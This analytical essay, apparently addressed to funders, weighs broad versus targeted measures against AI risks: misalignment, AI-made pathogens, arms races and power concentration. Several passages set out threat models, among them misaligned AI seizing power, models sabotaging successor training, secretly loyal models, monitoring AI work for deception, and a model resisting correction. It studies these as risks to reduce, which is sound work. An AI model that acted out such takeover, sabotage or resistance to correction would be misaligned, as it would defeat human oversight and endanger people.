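Anthropic's policy recommends the same measure, protecting model weights from theft, at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. For misaligned systems working inside a company, it instead recommends restricting what the systems can access, reviewing their code, monitoring them and gathering evidence about whether they tend to deceive people.

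Strong security is also difficult. Anthropic recommends roughly level four for the most dangerous models, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Level five is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" in a post announcing an earlier version of its policy.

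Monitoring inside the company may act on more of the pathways than weight security does. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The same logs could reveal an employee copying the weights for a terrorist, a model sabotaging the training of its successor, or an executive secretly training a model to obey only them. For highly capable models, Anthropic recommends controls that bind even a company's chief executive. However, a chief executive who controls the monitoring team could weaken the monitoring, so protection against power concentration depends heavily on outside reviewers.

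The best survey evidence on broad measures comes from *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024). They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as power grids, harm to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Incident reporting did best, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70 to 86 percent, and outside audits got 62 to 87 percent. Agreement on filtering dangerous inputs and outputs varied more, from 51 to 84 percent, and advanced information security also got mixed ratings.

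These answers suggest that the same few measures could help with very different risks. But the survey did not cover misaligned AI or arms races, and harm to democracy is only a rough match for power concentration. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to imagine ideal conditions, in which the law requires each measure, companies carry it out properly and a capable regulator checks their work. Most importantly, they asked whether a measure would work, not how much it would reduce the risk. An expert could agree that audits help against all four risks while expecting only a tiny reduction in each.

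Slower development has the broadest reach of the four measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it helps with misalignment. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models, so they make less progress on safety before models reach any given level of danger. Slower development also helps governments, because legislation and diplomacy take time however good the models are.

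One objection is that a slowdown would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that social measures depend much less on advanced models. A better model might help negotiators draft a treaty, but it can't make rival governments trust each other.

### How one risk feeds another

Besides sharing drivers, the pathways are connected because harm on one can raise the risk on another. In the closing discussion of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race that leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its models leaks, and somebody uses it to cause harm. A funder could interrupt this sequence by easing the competition, improving security or preparing for the attack. A successful security grant would lead to fewer biological attacks, but a biosecurity programme might never have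 considered funding it.

Some connections form a loop. In another of their examples, a race and a careless safety culture lead researchers to mistake general improvements in capability for progress on safety. This work speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the models and puts more pressure on competitors, so companies become even more careless. A connection can also make a catastrophe worse, as well as more likely. If militaries have built powerful autonomous weapons, for example, a later loss of control over AI could kill far more people.

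Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that work on existential risk has relied too much on targeted measures, such as technical research on controlling AI, and should pay more attention to broad ones. Their proposed international off-switch for dangerous AI systems would need much better monitoring of who is running powerful models. That monitoring could also help governments catch people who misuse them. These accounts are plausible, but a funder can't learn from them how strong the connections are. For example, if racing causes only a small fraction of leaks, reducing it is a poor way to prevent an attack with a leaked model.

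### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops the idea of interacting risks much further. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. The model has three claims:

- **Harms.** AI will cause several kinds of harm that it is useful to think about separately, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and greater inequality.
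- **Interaction.** The harms will make each other worse, so the total damage will be much greater than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe.** The combined damage will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

To support the interaction claim, Bales could have gone through the harms two at a time. For example, a cyberattack might let terrorists steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Instead, Bales concentrates on a more general mechanism, which is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. This could happen in four ways:

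- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which makes it harder for governments to function.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening and what to do.

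Bales then describes three ways a weakened society could suffer an existential catastrophe. A small group might use surveillance and autonomous weapons to gain extreme power, while divided institutions fail to stop it. Competition might lead companies and governments to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow targets, such as economic growth, even when this makes people worse off. Or AI systems might deliberately seize power, and an attempt that would fail today might succeed if they already ran much of the economy and people could no longer coordinate against them.

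The argument assumes that no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, that change is slow enough for people to follow it with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, and later relaxes them when describing where a polycrisis might lead. The model therefore gives someone who expects a sudden AI takeover in the next few years little reason to change their priorities.

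Bales aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail, but not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside most of the ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defences. Some interactions could also reduce the danger. A dramatic accident, for instance, might persuade governments to regulate AI more carefully and so prevent other harms.

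The model is therefore good evidence that interactions deserve attention, but not that they are large. Bales tentatively suggests that, if further work shows action is needed, the priorities should be preventing power concentration and protecting society's ability to respond to problems together. The second is a broad measure, but much of it would look more like support for public health, courts or reliable journalism than an AI programme.

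### The "many risks" argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite several risks in support of a single policy, which is that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking. People who favour racing believe the winner could gain enough power to control everyone else. Many of them accept that misaligned AGI would be dangerous, but expect technical research to solve that problem.

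Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that there are at least five risks, each of which could kill 100 million people or do something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AGI takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to take over the world.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
- Rapid disruption weakens society until it collapses and can't recover.
- People gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do what their users want, until humans no longer have any real influence.

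Solving alignment removes only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI. The other four risks don't depend on misalignment, though obedient systems might help people deal with them. Even if the first AGI is safe, a later one might be misaligned or fall into worse hands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing makes all of these risks worse because it gives up some safety for speed.

The risks have been described as independent, which is mostly right if it means that the arguments for them rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. All five arguments do assume that AI will become much more capable, but people who want to race to build it assume this too.

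The risks are statistically dependent. A fierce race would raise all five. The collapse scenario draws partly on Bales, whose model links social breakdown to power concentration and loss of control. Some risks can also move in opposite directions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that nobody can reliably use AGI to build a dictatorship unless the AGI does what they want. Evidence that alignment is easy would therefore make a misaligned takeover less likely but might make this kind of misuse more likely.

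The argument that most of the danger would remain after researchers solve alignment doesn't depend on the risks being statistically independent. Suppose each of the five risks has a probability of 5 percent, and solving alignment removes one without changing the others. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 22.6 to 18.5 percent. If they are mutually exclusive, it falls from 25 to 20 percent. If all five would always happen together, it stays at 5 percent, because the other four would still happen together.

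A more serious difficulty is that a country might accept all of this and still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To reflect the dangers of racing, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. But each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. They then lower the 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A country now gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, but it still does better by racing if the other races.

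Their case therefore relies on countries being able to influence each other, through agreements they can verify and enforce, or perhaps through threats. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study a race that has already begun. Its main result is that the risk of a catastrophe that hurts every competitor equally may not deter any of them. In a simplified example, releasing AGI first is worth 100 to a developer if nothing goes wrong, but carries a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 1,000. If this developer waits, its rival will release AGI with the same chance of catastrophe.

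- Releasing first has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- Waiting has an expected value of −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

The developer does better by releasing, although both developers would be better off if neither released, since each would then get zero. If the catastrophe costs 2,000 instead, the developer gets −320 by releasing and −400 by holding back, so releasing is still better by 80. Adding more catastrophes has the same effect as making one worse, as long as who releases first doesn't change how likely they are. If this developer's caution would make a catastrophe less likely, its cost no longer cancels out of the comparison.

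So the "many risks" argument gives governments a strong reason to want an agreement, but a much weaker reason to hold back alone. Tan suggests changing the incentives by making developers legally liable for unsafe releases and by sharing the winner's gains with the others. Both measures are broad because they would weaken the pressure behind several risks.

### A worked example

Broad measures can be undervalued when each programme counts only the reduction in its own risk. Suppose the four pathways carry 10, 5, 5 and 5 points of risk, their catastrophes are equally bad, and they rarely happen together, so the points can be added. A funder can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. The targeted project cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 2 points, while the broad one cuts every risk by a tenth. The broad project reduces total risk more, by 2.5 points, but no single programme would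 count more than 1 point of that.

| Pathway | Risk now | Cut by targeted project | Cut by broad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| AI-made pathogen | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arms race | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Power concentration | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 25 | 2 | 2.5 |

A single programme would choose the broad project because it does the most good in total, but four separate programmes could all turn it down. The misalignment team would prefer the targeted project, which gives it 2 points of benefit instead of 1. Each of the other teams would get only half a point from the broad project, and would reject it if it had a project of its own that removed, say, 0.8 points for the same price.

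Separate programmes can solve this by sharing the cost. If the misalignment team pays 40 percent and each of the others pays 20 percent, every team gets the equivalent of 2.5 points of benefit for the full price, a better rate than any of them can get alone. But someone has to notice the opportunity, estimate all four benefits and persuade four teams to pay, which is much easier inside one programme.

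The broad project's advantage is also fragile. It beats the targeted project only if it cuts each risk by more than 8 percent. If it does nothing about power concentration, its total falls to 2 points and the two projects tie. If it also does nothing about pathogens, its total falls to 1.5 points and the targeted project is better. The total would fall further if the project made one of the risks worse. Surveys like the one by Uuk and colleagues can't settle comparisons this close, because they don't show whether a measure cuts a risk by a tenth or a hundredth.

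### When a common cause has no common remedy

The main objection to a single programme is that risks with a common cause may still need quite different remedies. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and quitting lowers the risk of both, but the two diseases need different treatments and specialists. Similarly, slower AI development might reduce all four risks, but a funder who can't slow it down has to look for other measures, and many of those act mainly on one pathway.

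Vaccines can protect people from a pathogen but do nothing about a misaligned system that takes over through hacking and persuasion. DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for DNA that could be used to make a dangerous pathogen, is similarly specific. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI models, mainly addresses misalignment. It might also expose a model that somebody has secretly trained to help them seize power, but it wouldn't stop a government from openly using an obedient model to suppress its opponents.

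Experience at AI companies also suggests that targeted measures can be easier to put in place. In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous content. In a February 2026 post, the company says it was able to do this alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have added similar filters.

Pausing development has proved much harder to promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The revised policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. A funder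 comparing a broad measure with a targeted one therefore has to consider how likely the broad one is to be adopted. If the broad project in the worked example has a 50 percent chance of being adopted, its expected benefit is 1.25 points, below the 2 points from a targeted project that is sure to go ahead.

A measure can be targeted on one list of risks and broad on another. Vaccine research does little against three of the four AI pathways, but being able to develop vaccines quickly also helps against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and pathogens that people make without AI. The research would suit a biosecurity programme, whose staff would count all of those benefits, while staff on an AI programme might count only the protection against pathogens that AI helped to create.

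## When does reducing one AI risk increase another?

Some measures lower one AI risk and raise another, which is the best argument for estimating the pathways separately. Suppose a foundation pays for research that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably. Loss of control becomes less likely, but a general planning a coup also gets a more dependable tool. If the foundation tracks only "AI risk", it records a single overall effect and may never notice that the grant lowered one risk and raised the other.

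When reducing one risk increases another, specialists in regulation call it a risk-risk trade-off. *Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book on American health and environmental policy, describes air pollution controls that create hazardous solid waste and bans on dangerous chemicals that lead to riskier substitutes. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) adds car airbags, which were saving adults but killing children. The solution was to put children in the back seat and design airbags that adjust how they inflate. Wiener calls this a "risk-superior move", an option that reduces several risks together, and recommends looking for one before accepting a trade-off.

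Wiener thinks that existential risks justify precautions because nobody could learn from extinction the way regulators can usually learn from their mistakes, but warns that these precautions may make another catastrophe more likely.

Comparing two risks can also mislead if the analyst leaves out other options. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* makes this criticism of research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Weighing that technology's dangers against those of climate change plays down how different responses interact and ignores some alternatives, so it is likely to encourage too much reliance on the technology. Each of the four AI conflicts below is also easy to present as a choice between two bad options, but most have at least one other option.

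### Merging AI projects to end a race

Companies that are racing to build AGI have a reason to neglect safety. A government could end the domestic race by merging the companies into one project, but that project would have far more power than any of them had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This came close to proposing a merger of American AI projects. But the commission wanted the programme in order to race, so a merger for that purpose might reduce competition between American companies while intensifying it with China.

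Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes through the likely effects of a merger:

- **Racing at home** would fall, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, and competition has some benefits for safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, for example, and publish safety research to look responsible.
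- **Racing with China** could go either way. Pooling chips might give the United States a bigger lead and therefore more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.
- **Theft of model weights** would be harder, but thieves would have more to gain. Forethought expects a merger to do more to keep the weights from less capable groups than from China, which has both the skill and the motive to steal them.

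It is easier to predict that the project would concentrate power. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would remove another independent centre of power.

All of this would help someone planning a coup. A small group inside the project could keep the most advanced systems to itself or train them to be secretly loyal to it, and few outsiders would be able to detect this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, even without a plot, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI starts to improve itself very rapidly.

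Supporters of a merger can reply that a well-designed project need not hold so much power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought accepts that such rules would help but considers them less robust than real competitors, because a government can reverse a policy. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to solving the problem of concentrated power.

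Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. That seems reasonable, because a merger could reduce or increase the risk of misalignment depending on how China responds, while the harm from concentrated power is uncertain mainly in size. An international project might reduce that harm, since no single government would control it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that option, but it is a work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to continue. The 2024 note recommends measures that would help whether there is one project or several.

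### Restricting open weights to prevent misuse

Some developers publish their models' weights, so attackers don't need to steal them. Restricting publication makes it harder for terrorists and criminals to use the best models, but it also leaves those models in the hands of a few companies and the governments that oversee them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open weights let independent and poorly funded researchers study safety, and that keeping powerful AI in few hands risks a massive concentration of power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a commercial motive for releasing weights, since a company with too few chips to serve every user can still gain influence if others run its models.

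Those who favour restricting access to model weights stress that publishing them is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a dangerous user or improve a safeguard, but it loses most of that control once people have downloaded the weights. Publication can also make misalignment harder to manage, because nobody can ensure that every copy runs with proper safeguards.

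A government could instead allow open weights and watch for misuse, but this may reduce the risk of terrorism while making a dictatorship more likely. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which surveillance that is necessary to stop rogue actors gradually expands until it supports a totalitarian state.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a more targeted approach in October 2026. Before releasing the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the approach works, it is a risk-superior move, because people can still run and study the model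 but attackers get less help.

Moonshot's test measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
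| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But without them the new model would have improved on the old one by 57.2 percentage points, so they removed only about a sixth of the improvement. An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Moonshot may well have met its aim of not extending the frontier, but it still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

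This is probably because hacking and ordinary programming need many of the same skills. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a separate test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. A model that good at coding can probably work out a lot about software flaws without training data on attacks. Removing data might work better for knowledge about pathogens, if the dangerous parts are more specialised and fewer ordinary users need them, but Moonshot's results don't show whether it does.

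Targeted cuts also have a downside for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at helping defenders find them. Anyone with the weights and hacking material can also try to train the missing skills back in.

So steps like Moonshot's ease the conflict a little. They are most useful when a release would otherwise give attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and when the dangerous skill is easy to separate from the useful ones. For a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, a government might still have to choose between restricting the weights and accepting the danger. It may also have to decide quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint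 evaluation by British and American government institutes, gives 16 July as the release date of the earlier Kimi K3 and 27 July, eleven days later, as the deadline for publishing its weights.

### Making AI obedient

A misaligned system might resist correction and seize power, so many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. But a system that lets people change its goals will also let the wrong people change them, including someone planning a coup who wants AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

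Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine how far current alignment methods have this problem. One common method has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but someone with enough access can use the same method to train a model for harmful purposes. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that their own variant, in which an AI does the rating, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

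Whether reducing one AI risk increases another depends largely on whose wishes the system follows, and for how long. A system might share the goals its developers had at one moment, or it might keep following their wishes as these change. The second kind is safer if the developers discover a mistake, but it is also more useful to a plotter, who needs a system that will carry out a long plan and adapt when the plan changes.

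Companies can reply that they train models to refuse dangerous requests, not to obey every order. In principle, developers could also align an AI with the interests of everyone it affects, not just its owner's. An AI that firmly refused to help with a coup would lower both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this is possible and conclude that the trade-off depends on the methods used and isn't logically necessary. They remain worried because users regularly get around refusals and developers can train models to stop refusing.

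A model that resists every attempt to make it serve a dictator is also harder to correct, because it may wrongly decide that its developers are the dictator and prevent them from repairing it. A company could limit this problem by requiring several independent people to approve any change to the model's goals, but this works only while those people remain independent.

Reducing the risk of a coup can also reduce the risk of a misaligned AI takeover, even though making AI more obedient raises the first risk and lowers the second. People plotting a coup would have to trust AI systems with force and keep others from supervising those systems. If the systems had hidden goals, the plotters might hand them power that the systems could not have taken alone.

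This is a reason for funders to choose carefully among alignment projects rather than stop supporting them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it. There is no obvious way for this research to directly enable misuse, though a robust system that starts with bad goals could be hard to correct. They also expect social measures, such as outside risk assessments and legal liability, to involve fewer trade-offs than technical ones because they usually help with both risks.

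### Racing to keep authoritarian states from leading

Supporters of racing are also trying to prevent a catastrophe, since they fear that an authoritarian state will build AGI first and use it to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also called it imperative to win the race.

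If an authoritarian state that won the race to AGI would impose a permanent dictatorship, then racing to beat it lowers that risk. But racing also leaves developers less time to make each generation of models safe. It may not even reduce the overall risk of dictatorship, because a small group in the winning democracy could use AGI to take power there. Forethought asks whether people should prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Both of these dictatorship risks fall under the same heading, so splitting "AI risk" into the usual four headings wouldn't reveal the conflict between them.

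The best argument for racing is that a lead can give a country time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety and still finish first, but a two-month lead is too short for that. However, its leaders would have to slow down just when they seemed to have the most to lose by stopping, and after years of telling voters that speed was essential. Its rival would probably also speed up in response, which would shrink the lead.

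Rivals may be more likely to reach an agreement before a race begins. Tan contrasts two models. In one, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, countries choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's own model starts with the race already under way. Once a race has begun, Tan expects smaller AI disasters to do little to slow it, because the winner would still take almost everything.

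Tan's proposal to share the winner's gains could be a risk-superior move. Each side would have less to fear from losing if it knew it would keep its independence and get part of the benefits, so both could spend more time on safety. But the promise to share would only reassure them if the winner couldn't break it, and a winner powerful enough to dominate the world might be able to. Countries would therefore need to set up safeguards before either had won, for example by sharing control of the necessary chips.

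### How bad does the second risk have to be?

Once a funder has found a conflict, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of a misaligned takeover by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of a lasting dictatorship by 2. If T is the harm from a takeover and D the harm from a dictatorship, the policy is worthwhile when

3T > 2D, or D/T < 1.5.

So the policy does more good than harm only if the dictatorship is less than 1.5 times as bad as the takeover. This limit depends heavily on the forecasts. It falls to 0.75 if the policy raises the risk of dictatorship by 4 points instead of 2, and rises to 3 if the policy raises that risk by only 1 point.

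The ratio also depends on what happens after a takeover and on whose lives we count. The earlier example assumed 8 billion people alive today, 100 billion future people, and a dictatorship that makes every life a tenth worse. The table gives D/T on those assumptions for a takeover that kills everyone and for one that kills half of the people alive but leaves the survivors and all future generations living as well as they would have otherwise.

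| Who counts | Takeover kills everyone | Takeover kills half |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Everyone, including people who would never be born | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| People alive today, and future people only if they will actually exist | 1.35 | 2.7 |

The policy is worthwhile in four of the six cases. The exceptions are the two where future people count and the takeover leaves most of the future intact, because the dictatorship then harms 100 billion people whom the takeover would not have harmed. It is very optimistic to assume that kind of takeover, and a worse life under machine rule would lower the ratio. But the example shows that two people could accept the same forecasts and reasonably disagree about whether to support the policy.

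Someone who counts only extinction would ignore the extra risk of dictatorship. If one takeover in four led to extinction, they would credit the policy with reducing extinction risk by 0.75 points and consider it good, however terrible the dictatorship was.

A single p(doom) that includes dictatorship is only slightly better. It would fall by about 1 point, which again looks like an improvement, but only because the total treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Separate estimates are needed to show that one risk falls while the other rises.

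### Who would notice the conflict?

Estimating the risks separately doesn't require running separate programmes, which can hide the same conflicts. A misalignment team considering the policy would see a benefit of 3 points and want to fund it. The policy would also raise power concentration risk by 2 points, but even if both teams were careful, the power concentration team might not hear about the grant until the misalignment team had made it.

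Wiener describes the same problem in government. Agencies have narrow missions, and the law sometimes limits what they may consider. Specialists work in separate institutions, and the people who suffer the side effects often have no say in the decision. Graham and Wiener therefore recommended that agencies assess the full effects of their rules and notify each other when a rule affects another agency's work. They also wanted a central "council of risk analysts" to look ahead and settle trade-offs between agencies. The World Bank later cited this idea when it recommended national risk boards.

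A foundation could do something similar quite cheaply. Applicants for large grants could estimate their project's effect on each pathway, including any harm, and one person with authority over all the programmes could examine the conflicts. Wiener warns against chasing every possible side effect, because analysis takes time and money. A grant for screening DNA orders would probably need little checking, while a campaign to merge the leading AI companies would need a great deal.

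Separate teams could manage this trade-off by consulting each other. But if they disagreed about whether 3 points of one risk were worth 2 points of another, neither could settle the matter alone, so somebody would still have to be responsible for the total risk.

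## Does facing several risks change the value of reducing each one?

Suppose a biosecurity grant prevents a pandemic that would have killed everyone in 2035, but a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2040. The grant gave humanity five more years instead of a long future, so its value depended partly on the risk from AI, which it did not reduce. This dependence is weak for a funder choosing between pathways who thinks each extinction risk is below about 10 percent. It is much stronger for someone who thinks one pathway will probably kill everyone, and for anyone deciding whether to work on extinction risk at all.

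### Survival as a product

Suppose humanity faces n independent extinction risks, and s₁ is its chance of surviving the first, s₂ its chance of surviving the second, and so on. It has to survive them all, so its overall chance is

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

If a project raises s₁ by x, the overall chance rises by

(s₁ + x) × s₂ × … × sₙ − s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ = x × (s₂ × … × sₙ).

Reducing one risk is worth less when the other risks are high. The gain in humanity's overall chance of survival is the size of the reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. For example, a project might cut the risk from AI-made pathogens by 1 percentage point. If humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving all its other risks, the project adds 0.95 points to its overall chance. If that figure is 50 percent, the project adds 0.5 points, and if it is 10 percent, the project adds 0.1 points.

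An equal reduction is therefore also worth more on the likelier catastrophe. Raising s₁ by x adds x × s₂ × (the rest), while raising s₂ by x adds x × s₁ × (the rest), so the first is s₂/s₁ times as valuable as the second. If someone gives misaligned AI a 50 percent chance of causing extinction and pathogens a 1 percent chance, then by their estimates, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.99 points, while cutting the pathogen risk by one point raises it by only 0.5.

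When comparing the value of reducing two risks, the other risks cancel out if they are independent of both. A high risk of nuclear war, for instance, would make work on pathogens and work on misalignment less valuable in the same proportion. That could persuade a funder to support malaria nets instead, but it gives no reason to move money from one AI pathway to another.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, so its overall chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the first figure from 4 to 9 percent brings the overall chance to 3.6 percent, while raising the second from 40 to 80 percent brings it to only 3.2 percent. The 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one because it multiplies the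 overall chance by 2.25 rather than 2.

Hardly anyone thinks the world is that dangerous. When Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter pointed out that another of its examples gives humanity an overall chance of survival below 0.1 percent. The commenter argued that if each risk is at most 10 percent, the survival chances are all close to 1 and a funder can just add up the reductions. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth 10 percent more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80 percent, the increase is worth about 24 percent more. Elga credits Appendix D of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) with noting earlier that the effect almost disappears when the risks are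 small.

The same calculation for a wider range of forecasts, again with a second risk of 1 percent, gives:

| Larger risk | Value of a point off the larger risk, compared with a point off the 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 1.10 times |
| 20% | 1.24 times |
| 50% | 1.98 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times |

Most funders can ignore this adjustment, because nobody can estimate a grant's effect on an extinction risk to within 10 or even 24 percent. But it matters to someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. For them to prefer a biosecurity project to a misalignment project at the same price, it should reduce the risk it targets by nearly ten times as much.

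These comparisons are between equal reductions in percentage points, but reductions may also be larger for larger risks. If the same money could cut either a 20 percent risk or a 1 percent risk by a tenth, it would take 2 points off the first or 0.1 points off the second. That twentyfold difference matters far more than the extra 24 percent.

### Risks in later centuries

Background risk can also lie in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many estimates exaggerate the value of preventing extinction because they assume that humanity, once saved, will last for a million years or more. If every later century is dangerous too, preventing extinction now adds far less to the time humanity can expect to survive.

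The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, the same for every century. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected number of centuries it survives, counting this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r.

If the risk per century is r, cutting this century's risk by x adds x/r centuries on average. At a risk of 20 percent per century, taking 1 percentage point off this century's risk adds 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 centuries, or five years. At 1 percent per century, the same cut adds a hundred years.

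In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to make biological extinction 1 percent less likely than it would otherwise be, in a world that could support 10 billion people for a million years. On one of their three estimates, the chance of such an extinction is 0.005 to 0.014 percent per century. The table shows the cost per year of life saved on that estimate.

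| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, without background risk | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, project works in every century | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk of 1% per century, project works only in this century | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, project works in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, project works only in this century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

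(The first two rows match by coincidence. The gain from a project that works in every century is proportional to about 1/r², which at 1 percent happens to equal the 10,000 centuries in the original estimate.)

Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. On this estimate of the danger, biosecurity costs less than $100 per life-year only in the first two rows. But the lower rows depend on two separate corrections. Even at a total risk of 1 percent, assuming that the spending reduces risk only in this century makes each life-year a hundred times as expensive.

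Unlike the survival product, Thorstad's model assumes that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never happen in the same century, so the total risk is the sum r = b + n. A project that reduces b by one percentage point therefore raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by one percentage point, however dangerous AI is. Other risks lower the project's value only through their effect on later centuries.

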